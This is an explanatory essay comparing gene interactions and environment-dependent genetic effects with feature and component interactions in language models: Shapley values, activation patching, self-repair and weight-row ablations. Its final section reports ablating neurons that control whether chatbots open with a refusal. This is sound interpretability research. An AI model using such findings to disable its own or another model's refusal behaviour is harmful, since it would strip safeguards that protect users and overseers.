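How well a polygenic score predicts a trait depends on amplification and on how much the trait varies for other reasons. Durvasula and Price's scores explained an average of 9.2% of trait variance. If the remaining 90.8% were 1.5 times as large in another group, the same score would explain 9.2/(9.2 + 136.2), or 6.3%, even though no variant's effect had changed. Such cases seem to be common. In 108 combinations of trait and environment, heritability differed without any detectable change in the score's effect, which Durvasula and Price attribute mainly to differences in environmental variance.

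Sex made a larger difference than most of the environments. In 22 of the 33 traits, the genetic correlation between men and women was below 1, with an average of 0.92. For waist-to-hip ratio adjusted for body mass, it was 0.66, so a score built from men's data would predict women's body shape poorly. For autoimmune disease, the correlation was not significantly below 1, but common variants explained 23% of the variance in liability in men and 18% in women. Together, the interactions with sex explained about 4.0% of trait variance.

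Durvasula and Price also compared genetic effects on body mass index between people from the most and least deprived areas, and found both amplification and variant-specific changes. They didn't analyse age, which varied little in their sample (55 ± 8 years). *LDER-GE estimates phenotypic variance component of gene–environment interactions in human complex traits* reports interactions between genes and age for blood pressure, and cites two studies in which age altered the effect of a polygenic score on coronary artery disease. A doctor who uses a score should therefore check its accuracy in people of similar age, sex and circumstances.

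Estimating a variant's effect separately in each group can be less accurate than averaging the estimates across groups. Weine, Smith and colleagues' *Trade-offs in modeling context dependency in complex trait genetics* examines this choice. Suppose a variant's effects in two equally large groups differ by d, and each separate estimate has a standard error of s. The expected squared error of a separate estimate is s². Averaging the two estimates reduces the random error to s²/2 but adds a bias of d/2, for a total expected squared error of s²/2 + d²/4. The average is therefore more accurate whenever d is less than about 1.4s. Because most variants have tiny effects with relatively large standard errors, an additive model that ignores the environment can predict better even when the effects differ.

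### How many numbers an environment needs

If 1,000 variants each responded to 100 environments in their own way, describing their effects would take 100,000 numbers. Under pure amplification, where each environment multiplies every variant's effect by the same factor, it would take only 1,100, one for each variant and one for each environment. Dependence on the environment is low-dimensional if a few numbers per environment are enough to describe how the effects change.

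Ardell and colleagues found something close to this in yeast. The six environments in which they grew their 42 strains combined two temperatures, 30 and 37 °C, with three levels of acidity. For most of the 94 mutations, the effect on growth roughly followed

effect = b × (strain's growth rate − pivot) + remainder.

The slope b depends on the mutation, while the environment determines the pivot, the growth rate at which a typical mutation switches from helpful to harmful. Suppose b is −0.2 and the pivot is 0.30 per hour. The mutation raises the growth rate of a strain growing at 0.20 by 0.02 and lowers that of a strain growing at 0.40 by the same amount. In an environment with a pivot of 0.20, the same mutation has no effect on a strain growing at 0.20.

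Ardell and colleagues allowed each mutation a different slope in each environment, which explained an average of 45% of the variance in its effects. Using one slope per mutation across all six environments explained 43%, so the extra slopes added almost nothing. A constant ranking of strains across environments can't explain this, since 34 of the 42 strains were in the faster half in at least one environment and in the slower half in another.

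They also tested the idea on a seventh medium, using earlier data from 163 strains. After they estimated the medium's pivot, their equation correctly predicted how the spread and skewness of mutation effects varied from strain to strain. That is a good test of the overall distribution, but it doesn't show that the equation can predict the effects of particular mutations. More than half of the variance in individual effects remained unexplained, though some of that was measurement error. Using the equation also requires measuring how fast each strain grows in the new environment.

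A newer test by Brooks, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Interactions between epistasis and pleiotropy in generic models of complex traits*, is less encouraging. They identify two regimes in which a mutation's global epistasis in one environment should be predictable from its global epistasis in others. In one, interactions are widespread and random, and in the other, a mutation's effects across environments follow a shared structure. When they measured many yeast mutations in several environments, only a subset fitted either regime, although two of their models described that subset accurately. The team includes Gautam Reddy and Michael Desai, whose theory Ardell and colleagues had used to explain their results, so the team had no obvious reason to look for exceptions.

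Natural yeast variants also include exceptions. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, most loci affected growth only in particular conditions. At two genes, *WHI2* and *FLO11*, the same version sped up growth in one condition and slowed it in another. A pivot could explain some reversals like these, but one number per environment seems less able to explain why different loci matter in different conditions.

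The choice of environments may account for some of the disagreement. Temperature and acidity affect the whole cell, while a drug may block a single enzyme and change the effects of only the genes connected to that enzyme. Ardell and colleagues say that the pattern they found may not hold for drugs or more extreme conditions.

Researchers could settle whether dependence on the environment is low-dimensional in yeast by measuring the effects of a few hundred mutations, including natural variants, in dozens of strains and about 100 environments, including many drugs and nutrients. They would fit a model that describes each environment with a few numbers, using most of the environments and leaving out the rest. In each left-out environment, they would estimate those numbers from the effects of 20 mutations and then predict the effects of all the others. The dependence would be low-dimensional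 if two or three numbers predicted the effects almost as well as repeating the measurements would, and if adding new kinds of environment didn't increase how many numbers were needed. If each new drug required another number, geneticists would have to measure the effects of mutations in each environment they cared about.

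## Interactions between features in neural networks, and how far the comparison with genes goes

Each prompt is a new environment for the parts of a language model, and researchers cannot test every prompt, so they measure effects within one prompt or average them over a sample. Geneticists face the same choice between studying one strain and studying a population, and the mathematics is the same. In the most closely tested language models, the effects of single words explain roughly 30% to 85% of how the output changes when words are removed. A few dozen to a few hundred interactions explain much of the rest, but only for the text in which they were measured.

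### Why the output is not a sum

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Every effect would be additive if later layers only multiplied these numbers by fixed weights and added them up, but three other operations prevent this.

Nonlinear units are the simplest source of interaction between features. A common type outputs its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit's input starts at −1 and two features each add 1. Either feature alone brings the input to 0, so the unit outputs 0, but both together give an output of 1, the same pattern as in the haploid sweet peas.

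An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier words, so more weight on one word means less on the others. Its output is the weighted average of the words' values. Suppose "good" has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 1, and "film" has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 0. The output is 0.6. Without "film", all the weight goes to "good" and the output is 1. So "film" lowers the output by 0.4 even though its own value is 0.

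Normalization rescales a list of numbers to a standard length, here 1. The list (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher sets the first number to 0, the list becomes (0, 4), which normalizes to (0, 1). Removing the first number therefore raises the second number's normalized value from 0.8 to 1, even though its original value is still 4.

### Scoring "not bad"

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a review, and a researcher deletes words to see how the score changes. The scores here are invented.

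| Words left in | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −1 |
| "not bad" | +0.4 |

The interaction term is 0.4 − (−0.2) − (−1) + 0 = 1.6, which is larger than either word's own effect.

Many explanations of a model's output still give each word a single number, often its Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. A player's value is the average change in winnings from adding that player, taken over every possible order of adding the players. "Not" changes the score by −0.2 if it is added first and by 0.4 − (−1) = 1.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is +0.6. "Bad" changes the score by −1 if it is added first and by 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 if it is added second, so its value is −0.2.

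The two values add up to the full score of 0.4, and each includes half of the interaction. But "not" does not raise the score by 0.6 in any context. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a real model, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from the pair.

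With two words, Shapley values equal Fisher's average effects in a population where each word is present half the time, but with more words they differ. In the trait that needs three variants, each at a frequency of one half, a variant's average effect is ¼, because the other two are both present a quarter of the time. Its Shapley value is ⅓, because it is the last variant added in a third of the possible orders. Shapley values always account for the whole output, while average effects give the best additive predictions. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues found that average effects explained 84% of the variation in a model's score and estimated Shapley values explained 62%. For reviews of 32 words or more, the Shapley values predicted worse than guessing the average score every time.

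### One expansion for words and genes

Any function of parts that are either on or off can be written as a baseline plus single effects, pairwise terms, three-way terms and so on. With "not" and "bad" coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the sentiment score is

y = 0 − 0.2x₁ − x₂ + 1.6x₁x₂.

This is the Möbius expansion. It measures every effect from a reference, here the empty text, just as some biochemists measure from the wild type. In the Walsh–Hadamard expansion, which uses +1 and −1 and measures from the average, the same score is

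y = −0.2 + 0.3z₁ − 0.1z₂ + 0.4z₁z₂.

The squares of the last three coefficients are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, so the interaction accounts for 0.16/0.26, or 62%, of the variance. Both expansions reproduce the four scores exactly, and one can convert either into the other or into Shapley values. Kang and colleagues search for interactions in the Walsh–Hadamard form because small errors stay small in it but can grow in the Möbius form. Park and colleagues similarly criticized measuring high-order interactions in proteins relative to the wild type.

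Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used Shapley values and the Möbius expansion on both genes and neurons. They studied five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. Experimenters had measured 21 of the 32 combinations of deletions, and a statistical model filled in the other 11. After dropping the small terms, Kaufman and colleagues were left with

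survival = *RAD18* × (0.26 *REV3* + 0.17 *RAD24* + 0.12 *ELG1* + 0.20 *REV3* × *RAD24* + 0.15 *REV3* × *ELG1* + 0.10 *RAD24* × *ELG1*),

where each gene is 1 if intact and 0 if deleted. The fifth gene dropped out. The formula gives three different answers to how much each gene contributes:

| Gene | Gain from adding it to a cell with none of the others | Loss from deleting it in an intact cell | Shapley value |
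|---|---|---|---|
| *RAD18* | 0% | 100% | 42.5% |
| *REV3* | 0% | 61% | 24.7% |
| *RAD24* | 0% | 47% | 18.5% |
| *ELG1* | 0% | 37% | 14.3% |
| Total | 0% | 245% | 100% |

The first two columns describe real experiments. The Shapley values add up because the method requires them to, and they don't predict the result of any single deletion.

The same analysis worked on the nervous system of a worm. Other researchers had used a laser to destroy combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons and recorded how well the worms found four chemicals. One pair, ASE, mattered most for every chemical. Another, ASH, made the worms worse at the task on average, and for three of the four chemicals the two pairs suppressed each other's contributions. But only 31 of the 256 combinations had been tested, so most of the data came from the statistical model. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*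 later applied the Shapley method to all the neurons and connections of an artificial network.

### How many terms a language model needs

An expansion is exact if it includes every term, but for 64 words there are 2⁶⁴ terms, or about 18 billion billion. It is useful only if it is sparse, meaning that a small number of terms account for most of the output.

Kang and colleagues looked for those terms by masking random sets of words and rerunning the model. Masking a word reverses the sign of every Walsh–Hadamard term that includes it. Their program, SPEX, designs the masks so that each term has its own pattern of reversals, then identifies the terms from these patterns using a method for correcting errors in digital messages. They tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small model trained to judge sentiment, and on two kinds of reading-comprehension question with Llama-3.2-3B. The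 last two columns show how much of the variation in output the terms explained on new masks.

| Text | Length | Terms found | Single effects only | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 84% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 118 | 66% | 87% |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 59% | 71% |
| Passages for questions | 32–63 words | 77 | 29% | 58% |
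| Passages for questions | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 48% | 55% |
| Wikipedia articles | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 38% | 87% |
| Wikipedia articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 53% | 63% |

About a hundred terms out of billions of billions can therefore explain most of a model's response to masking. But the explanations of the shortest reviews were hardly sparse, since the program kept an average of 37% of all possible terms. The program finds fewer terms in long texts, but this probably does not mean that long texts are simpler. It can identify only a limited number of terms from its 16,000 to 43,000 runs per text, and in the film reviews the unexplained share grows with length.

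Other groups have plotted interactions from largest to smallest and found nearly all of them close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) includes such plots for eleven language models. These plots are weaker evidence than the share of variation explained, because millions of tiny interactions could still add up, as those between common human variants might.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the computation needed for the search about tenfold by using a pattern in the terms. Dropping a single word from a large interaction usually leaves a set of words whose term is also large. This held more than 80% of the time in samples from two tasks. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Geneticists make a similar assumption when they look for interactions only among variants with known average effects, as Fu and colleagues did.

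The pattern partly reflects the choice of reference, though. The Walsh–Hadamard form spreads a pure three-way interaction over single and pairwise effects as well, so the interaction will look hierarchical even if no part has an effect alone.

Interactions can also suggest why a model gave a particular wrong answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is a single example, but separate word scores couldn't have expressed that explanation.

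Random masking also removes about half the words, which produces texts that nobody would write. Interactions found in these texts may matter more in ordinary text, or less, just as interactions found in laboratory crosses may not apply to human populations.

### Features inside the network

Researchers who study a network's internal workings usually want to measure the effects of features rather than words. A feature is a direction in the activations that seems to represent something, such as a topic or whether a noun is plural. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations as a sum of a small number of directions. The activations are then a sum of features, but the original network's output may not be a sum of the features' separate effects, because the remaining layers process the activations further.

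Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how close the output is to additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one position in the text, removed random subsets of them, and fitted an additive model to the results. They did this for six tasks in each of three language models. In many cases, the additive model left little of the variance unexplained. When Mistral-7B had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, for example, the unexplained share was typically 2.2%.

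They then mixed the 16 features into 16 new directions that covered the same part of the activations and had the same total. The typical unexplained share rose in all 18 combinations of model and task, reaching 12.0% in the Mistral task. Additivity therefore depends on how a researcher divides up the activations, much as it depends on the measurement scale in genetics. Adding pairwise terms raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings of the subsets from 0.978 to 0.996.

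This result is encouraging for people who explain behavior with these features, but the test was fairly easy. The features were in the later part of each model, where fewer layers remain in which they can interact. Each additive model covered only one prompt, so the features could have quite different effects in another prompt.

### Recovering gene effects from a network

Geneticists also train neural networks to predict traits from DNA. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) tested whether such a network finds the right interactions, using simulated data in which the true interactions are known. The data covered 10,000 haploid individuals with 64 loci and five traits. Additive effects explained all the genetic variance in one trait but only 12% in another. The network's predictions explained at least 97% of the variance in each trait among individuals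 left out of training.

The team had built the network so that its output for any individual exactly equals a weighted sum of that individual's alleles, coded +1 and −1. The weights are the output's derivatives, which show how fast the output changes as each input changes. They can differ between individuals. If locus i has an additive effect βᵢ and interacts with locus j, its weight should be

βᵢ + βᵢⱼxⱼ,

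where xⱼ is the allele at locus j. Suppose βᵢ is 2 and βᵢⱼ is 3. The weight is then 5 in individuals with one allele at locus j and −1 in those with the other. If the two alleles are equally common, the average weight is 2, which is the additive effect, and the variance of the weight is 9, the square of the interaction. If 80% of individuals have the first allele, the average rises to 3.8, because it is now Fisher's average effect in a different population.

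Arcadia Science recovered the additive effects very closely in all five traits. The team also identified which loci interacted from the variances, without testing pairs, but the variances were about 0.8 of the expected size. The simulation was an ideal case, with allele frequencies near one half and loci inherited independently, though the method also worked when the team added environmental noise.

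A network can reveal only the interactions it has learned. In earlier simulations, Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025) found that a network needed at least 20% as many individuals as there were possible pairs of loci before it began to learn epistasis. With less data, it learned only additive effects. Sixty-four loci have 2,016 pairs, so 10,000 individuals were more than enough. Ten thousand loci have about 50 million pairs, so by the same rule a network would need data from 10 million people. If a network trained on a human biobank finds no epistasis, it may have had too little data to learn it.

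### Attribution graphs

Arcadia's exact sums rely on a simple kind of network. A language model also has attention and more complicated nonlinear units, and the same method works there only if one treats some of these operations as constants when taking the derivatives.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic took a related approach in 2025 with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The researchers replace the model's nonlinear layers with sparse features, run the prompt, and fix the attention weights and normalization factors at the values recorded during that run. The path from one feature to the next then involves only multiplication by constants and addition, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the size of each contribution can be read off.

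The drawback is that the graph omits the interactions that attention and normalization cause. In the example with "good" and "film", a graph would attribute 0.6 to "good" and 0 to "film". That is a fair account of where the 0.6 came from, but it implies that deleting "film" would change nothing, when the output would rise to 1.

The contributions don't carry over to other prompts either. In a longer review, the same head might give "good" a weight of 0.1, and the word's contribution would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 although the model and the word are the same. So researchers have to build a new graph for each prompt or explain what sets the attention weights, which are fixed in the graph. They could average many graphs, but the result would depend on the mix of prompts. Even within one prompt, the sums become unreliable if an intervention is large enough to switch other features on or off.

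Wimsatt's warning about forgetting the conditions that additivity depends on applies only partly here, because the people who build these graphs fix the conditions deliberately. Readers are at greater risk, since they may mistake a clear diagram of one prompt for a description of the whole model.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The likenesses are close enough that one can translate most of the vocabulary:

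| Genetics | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Wild type | Intact network |
| Deleting a gene | Ablating a component |
| Genetic background | The rest of the prompt and the other active features |
| Population | A collection of prompts |
| Average effect | Effect averaged over that collection |
| Risk, or log-odds of disease | Probability, or log-odds, of a word |

A feature's average effect depends on the collection of prompts, just as a gene's average effect depends on the population. If a fraction q of reviews contain "bad", the average effect of "not" in the invented model is −0.2 + 1.6q. It is −0.04 when a tenth of reviews contain "bad" and +0.6 when half do, so two researchers with different samples could find effects of opposite sign and both be right about their own samples.

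As in genetics, the measured effect of a component in a neural network can depend on the choice of reference, because each way of ablating the component sets a different one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation with lesion studies, in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain to learn what it does.

Experiments are much easier on networks. A network gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding, so a researcher can measure a small interaction on one prompt without thousands of repeats. Testing every combination of ten components, each switched on or off, takes 1,024 runs. A network's weights also stay fixed unless someone trains it further, while a yeast strain may pick up new mutations before anyone measures it. Biochemists argue over whether an S-shaped curve produces the interactions they observe, but the function that converts a language model's final scores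 into probabilities is known exactly, and researchers can measure effects before that step.

The parts of a network are much less clearly defined than those of a genome. A locus is a physical stretch of DNA that every geneticist can find, whereas features and their interactions depend on the method that produced the features. *PolySAE* (2026), which adds pairwise and three-way terms to a sparse autoencoder, found that the features for "coffee" and "star" interact in texts about Starbucks. Another autoencoder might have learned a separate feature for Starbucks, which would make the interaction unnecessary. Ma and colleagues' mixed directions make the same problem measurable. A claim that a network has few interactions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the features.

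Average effects are useful in breeding because they predict the next generation. Features have no offspring, so average effects also lack this justification in neural networks. The nearest parallel is training, in which each step adjusts the weights according to how the error would change on average over a batch of examples. That helps explain how a network came to be the way it is, but it doesn't justify using an average over prompts to describe what a feature does in a single prompt. Someone who wants to remove a harmful behavior in every context may care more about the contexts where a feature's effect is weakest or reversed.

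## Whether the effects of ablating network components add up

A researcher who wants to remove a behavior from a network usually ablates components one at a time, ranks them by the damage, and then ablates the highest-ranked ones together. This works if the combined damage is close to the sum of the individual damages. In the models tested so far, it is close for many sets of components but not for others, including some that matter most for a task. Two ablations together can do far more damage than the sum predicts, or almost no damage, and their separate effects don't show which will happen.

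### The interaction inside activation patching

Much of the evidence comes from one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary", using the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the conversion can't create interactions in it. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, and grouped the 26 by role.

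Activation patching needs two inputs. Here the clean input, a, is the sentence above, and the corrupted input, a′, is a sentence of the same form with other names, none of them repeated. For a head M, there are four possible runs:

| Run | Input to the network | Head M's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean | Corrupted |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean |
| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Corrupted |

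The standard patching score is the loss from corrupting the head in a clean run, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). One can also restore the head in a corrupted run and measure the gain, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the loss exceeds the gain by

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

This is the interaction term for two loci, with head M as one locus and everything that reaches the later layers without passing through M as the other. The patching score is the gain, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure effect, plus an interaction.

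The interaction's size depends on how far apart the clean and corrupted inputs are and on whether the later layers are linear. Suppose the later layers square their input, which is the head's output plus everything else. Both parts are 0 in the corrupted run, and in the clean run the head supplies 1 and the rest supplies 3. The output is 16 when both parts are clean, 9 when only the rest is clean, 1 when only the head is clean, and 0 when neither is, so the interaction is 16 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 6. If the clean values were half as large, 0.5 and 1.5, the interaction would be 4 − 2.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 1.5, a quarter as much. If the later layers multiplied their input by 5 instead of squaring it, the original values would give 20 − 15 − 5 + 0 = 0, and the interaction would stay 0 however far apart the inputs were.

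Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the interaction equals the change in the head's output times the change in everything else times the average curvature of the later layers between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the later layers are linear. It is also zero in a nonlinear network if the head and the rest feed separate calculations whose results the network then adds. Crow made the same argument about small gene effects using a Taylor series, which gave an approximation rather than an exact equation like this one.

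The rule predicts that the two ways of patching will agree when the inputs are similar. In GPT-2 small, they ranked the heads almost identically when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new ones. The two methods agreed less in larger models. In the Mary and John task with new names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small. In a task about which year comes later, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

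Using similar inputs hides some components, so it doesn't solve the problem. Swapping the names leaves one name repeated, so the heads that detect the repetition behave much as before. Head L5H5 (layer 5, head 5) has the second-highest patching score when the names are new, but drops out of the top 26 when they are swapped. Similarly, a cross between two strains can't reveal a locus where both carry the same allele.

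Artificial test cases can also make patching look safer than it is. Researchers often check their methods on small networks compiled from hand-written programs, where they know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks and found essentially no interaction in 99. A method that assumes additivity could therefore pass these tests and still fail on a trained model.

### One head with two effects

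In GPT-2 small, the two measures give very different pictures of the same heads:

| Head | Role | Gain when restored (pure effect) | Loss when corrupted (patching score) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | Keeps other heads from copying the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
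| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Favors the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by pure effect but twelfth by patching score. L9H6 ranks second by pure effect but 142nd by patching score, which makes it appear to be one of the most harmful heads in the network. L5H5 and L8H6 show the opposite pattern, ranking higher by patching score than by pure effect. Restoring either of them alone does almost nothing because they depend on a repeated name, which the corrupted sentence lacks, much as a sweet pea with only one of the colour factors stays white.

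Calling the gain "pure" is misleading because it is the head's effect in the context of the corrupted input, not its effect free of context. The effect of the yeast gene *RAD18* also depended on context. Adding it to a cell that lacked the other repair genes did nothing, but deleting it from an intact cell removed all of the repair benefit. The loss in the clean run measures what would happen if someone disabled a head in normal use, while the gain measures what the head can do without help from the rest of the circuit.

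Both numbers are also averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across these pairs is larger than the average.

### Ablating many heads at once

For a circuit of 26 heads, the Möbius expansion of the joint effect has 325 pairwise and 2,600 three-way interactions, besides larger ones.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their activations with those from the corrupted input. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the difference between "Mary" and "John" by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added up, ablating all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19. Ablating them all actually lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. This was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

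The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but once it is removed, ablating them improves the score by 1.08. Yeast geneticists would call this suppression. Global epistasis with a curve that only rises can't explain this change of sign, or the one seen in L10H7, the head that favors the wrong name. L10H7's patching score is −1.25 in the intact network but +0.27 after the heads that copy the right name are removed.

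Interactions between pairs of heads are easier to interpret. L5H5 helps detect the repeated name, and L8H6 uses that information. Ablating them separately reduces performance by 1.08 and 1.21, but ablating both reduces it by about 1.79 instead of 2.30, because ablating L5H5 already removes part of L8H6's contribution. The joint effect is also smaller than the sum of the separate effects in all 36 pairs that combine a head of L8H6's kind with a head that supplies it with information.

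By contrast, when components do overlapping work, removing them together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In the task about years, a model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and should prefer endings above 32. In GPT-2 small, removing the feed-forward part of layer 1 (the part that processes each word separately) worsens performance by 0.374, and removing that of layer 2 worsens it by 0.517. Removing both worsens it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. In yeast, the counterpart of this pattern is synthetic lethality, and the counterpart of the previous one is masking.

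### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later components sometimes compensate for its loss. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and researchers now usually call it self-repair. The weights stay the same, but the later components respond differently because their input lacks the ablated component's contribution.

The simplest case is a backup that acts only when the main component is absent. Let q be 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is absent, and define b the same way for the backup. If the output is q + (1 − q)b, it is 1 when the network is intact or has lost one component, and 0 when it has lost both. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single components in the intact network can't always distinguish such a backup from a component that does nothing, because the two can have the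 same activation, derivative and ablation effect.

GPT-2 small comes close to this case. Wang and colleagues had found three main heads that copy the right name and eight backups. Gong and colleagues set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured how far the difference between the two names fell from its normal 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
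| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the 11 heads together had almost twice the effect predicted by adding their separate effects, while the effects of ablating a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Someone who tested only the three main heads would have found nearly perfect additivity and concluded that those heads hardly matter.

Gong and colleagues also traced where the compensation comes from. The three main heads normally contribute 2.52 directly to the difference between the names. After their removal, the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. That of the remaining 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest may come from L10H7, which stops favoring the wrong name when the main heads are gone. Removing the main heads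 while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the difference by 0.57 more than removing the main heads alone, so the change in the backups' outputs prevents some of the damage.

Normalization can also look like repair, because removing one contribution enlarges the others. But when Gong and colleagues held the normalization factors fixed, the backup components' effects still increased by about 80% as much.

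Conditional co-ablation searches for backup heads by measuring the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact network and again after removing the main heads, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method that uses only the intact network. Two other rankings from the intact network do much better than that standard method. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the main heads gives 93%. Ranking them by how much attention they pay to the right name gives 96%, but this works only if researchers already know what the backups do. When three other heads that did about as much damage were removed instead of the main ones, the figure for conditional co-ablation fell to about 40%, so the backups respond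 to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. Using only pairwise interactions with the main heads gave 93%, which suggests that triples and larger groups add little here.

Evidence that other models have hidden backups of this kind is weaker. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, plus ten more that their method chose. Removing those ten always did more damage than removing ten random heads, by a factor of 6.7 on average. But choosing heads with a gradient-based ranking of the intact networks gave a factor of 6.9. These results show that the method finds important heads, but not that those heads were dormant before the first four were removed.

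### Rows that hide or cancel each other

The largest departures from additivity involve single rows of weights in a feed-forward network. Each row of the last weight matrix computes one number in the layer's output, and setting the row to zero removes that number. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares studied rows with unusually large activations in *Structure is not mechanism* (2026). They measured damage by the model's loss, which rises as its predictions get worse.

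One of their models, DNABERT-2, learned to fill in missing pieces of DNA. Removing row 264 of layer 9 raised its loss by 0.022, and removing row 294 raised it by 0.006. Removing both raised it by 2.04, about 70 times the sum of the separate increases. When the researchers only halved the two rows, the interaction, meaning the excess over that sum, fell from 2.01 to 0.05. If the loss had constant curvature, halving both changes would have left a quarter of the interaction, or 0.50. The loss must therefore curve much more sharply as the rows approach zero, so a test that shrank the rows only slightly would have revealed almost none of the interaction.

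They then removed various combinations of ten such rows from DNABERT-2 and predicted the damage from 20 combinations they had left out of the fitting. An additive model with fitted effects explained 58% of the variance, and adding all 45 pairwise terms raised this to 79%. When they halved the rows instead, the figures were 52% and 89%. The fitted additive model did better than adding up the effects of halving each row alone, which predicted worse than guessing the average. Park and colleagues saw a similar contrast in proteins, where effects averaged over many backgrounds predicted far better than effects measured from the wild type.

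SmolLM2, a text model with 1.7 billion parameters, has three rows in layer 7 that combine in three different ways:

| Rows removed | Increase in loss | Sum of separate increases |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 698.9% | |
| 161 | 287.2% | |
| 749 | 2.2% | |
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% |
| 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% |

Removing row 749 from the intact model has almost no effect, but removing it along with row 161 cancels the enormous damage caused by removing row 161 alone. A mistake in restoring the weights between tests could produce the same pattern, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code and got the same numbers. They do not know the mechanism.

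Removing row 749 makes the intact model slightly worse but makes a model without row 161 much better. Because the effect changes direction, no change of scale can remove this interaction, so it is specific epistasis, as in Cordell's mice. The interaction in the DNABERT-2 pair is different because a threshold applied to an additive hidden quantity could produce it.

Tzanakakis and colleagues present these cases as proof that such interactions exist, and make no claim about how common they are. They chose rows with extreme activations, whereas the typical effect of removing a randomly chosen row was close to zero in a survey of 22 models.

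### Sets that nearly add

The best evidence for additivity comes from neurons that influence whether a chatbot begins its answer with a refusal. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, scored refusal by how much the model favors opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure". They ablated all 105 pairs of the 15 most important neurons in each of four models. In Qwen3-4B, among pairs with a measurable effect, the joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects by about 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 6% for neurons in the same layer and 26% for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test cannot show whether they add up.

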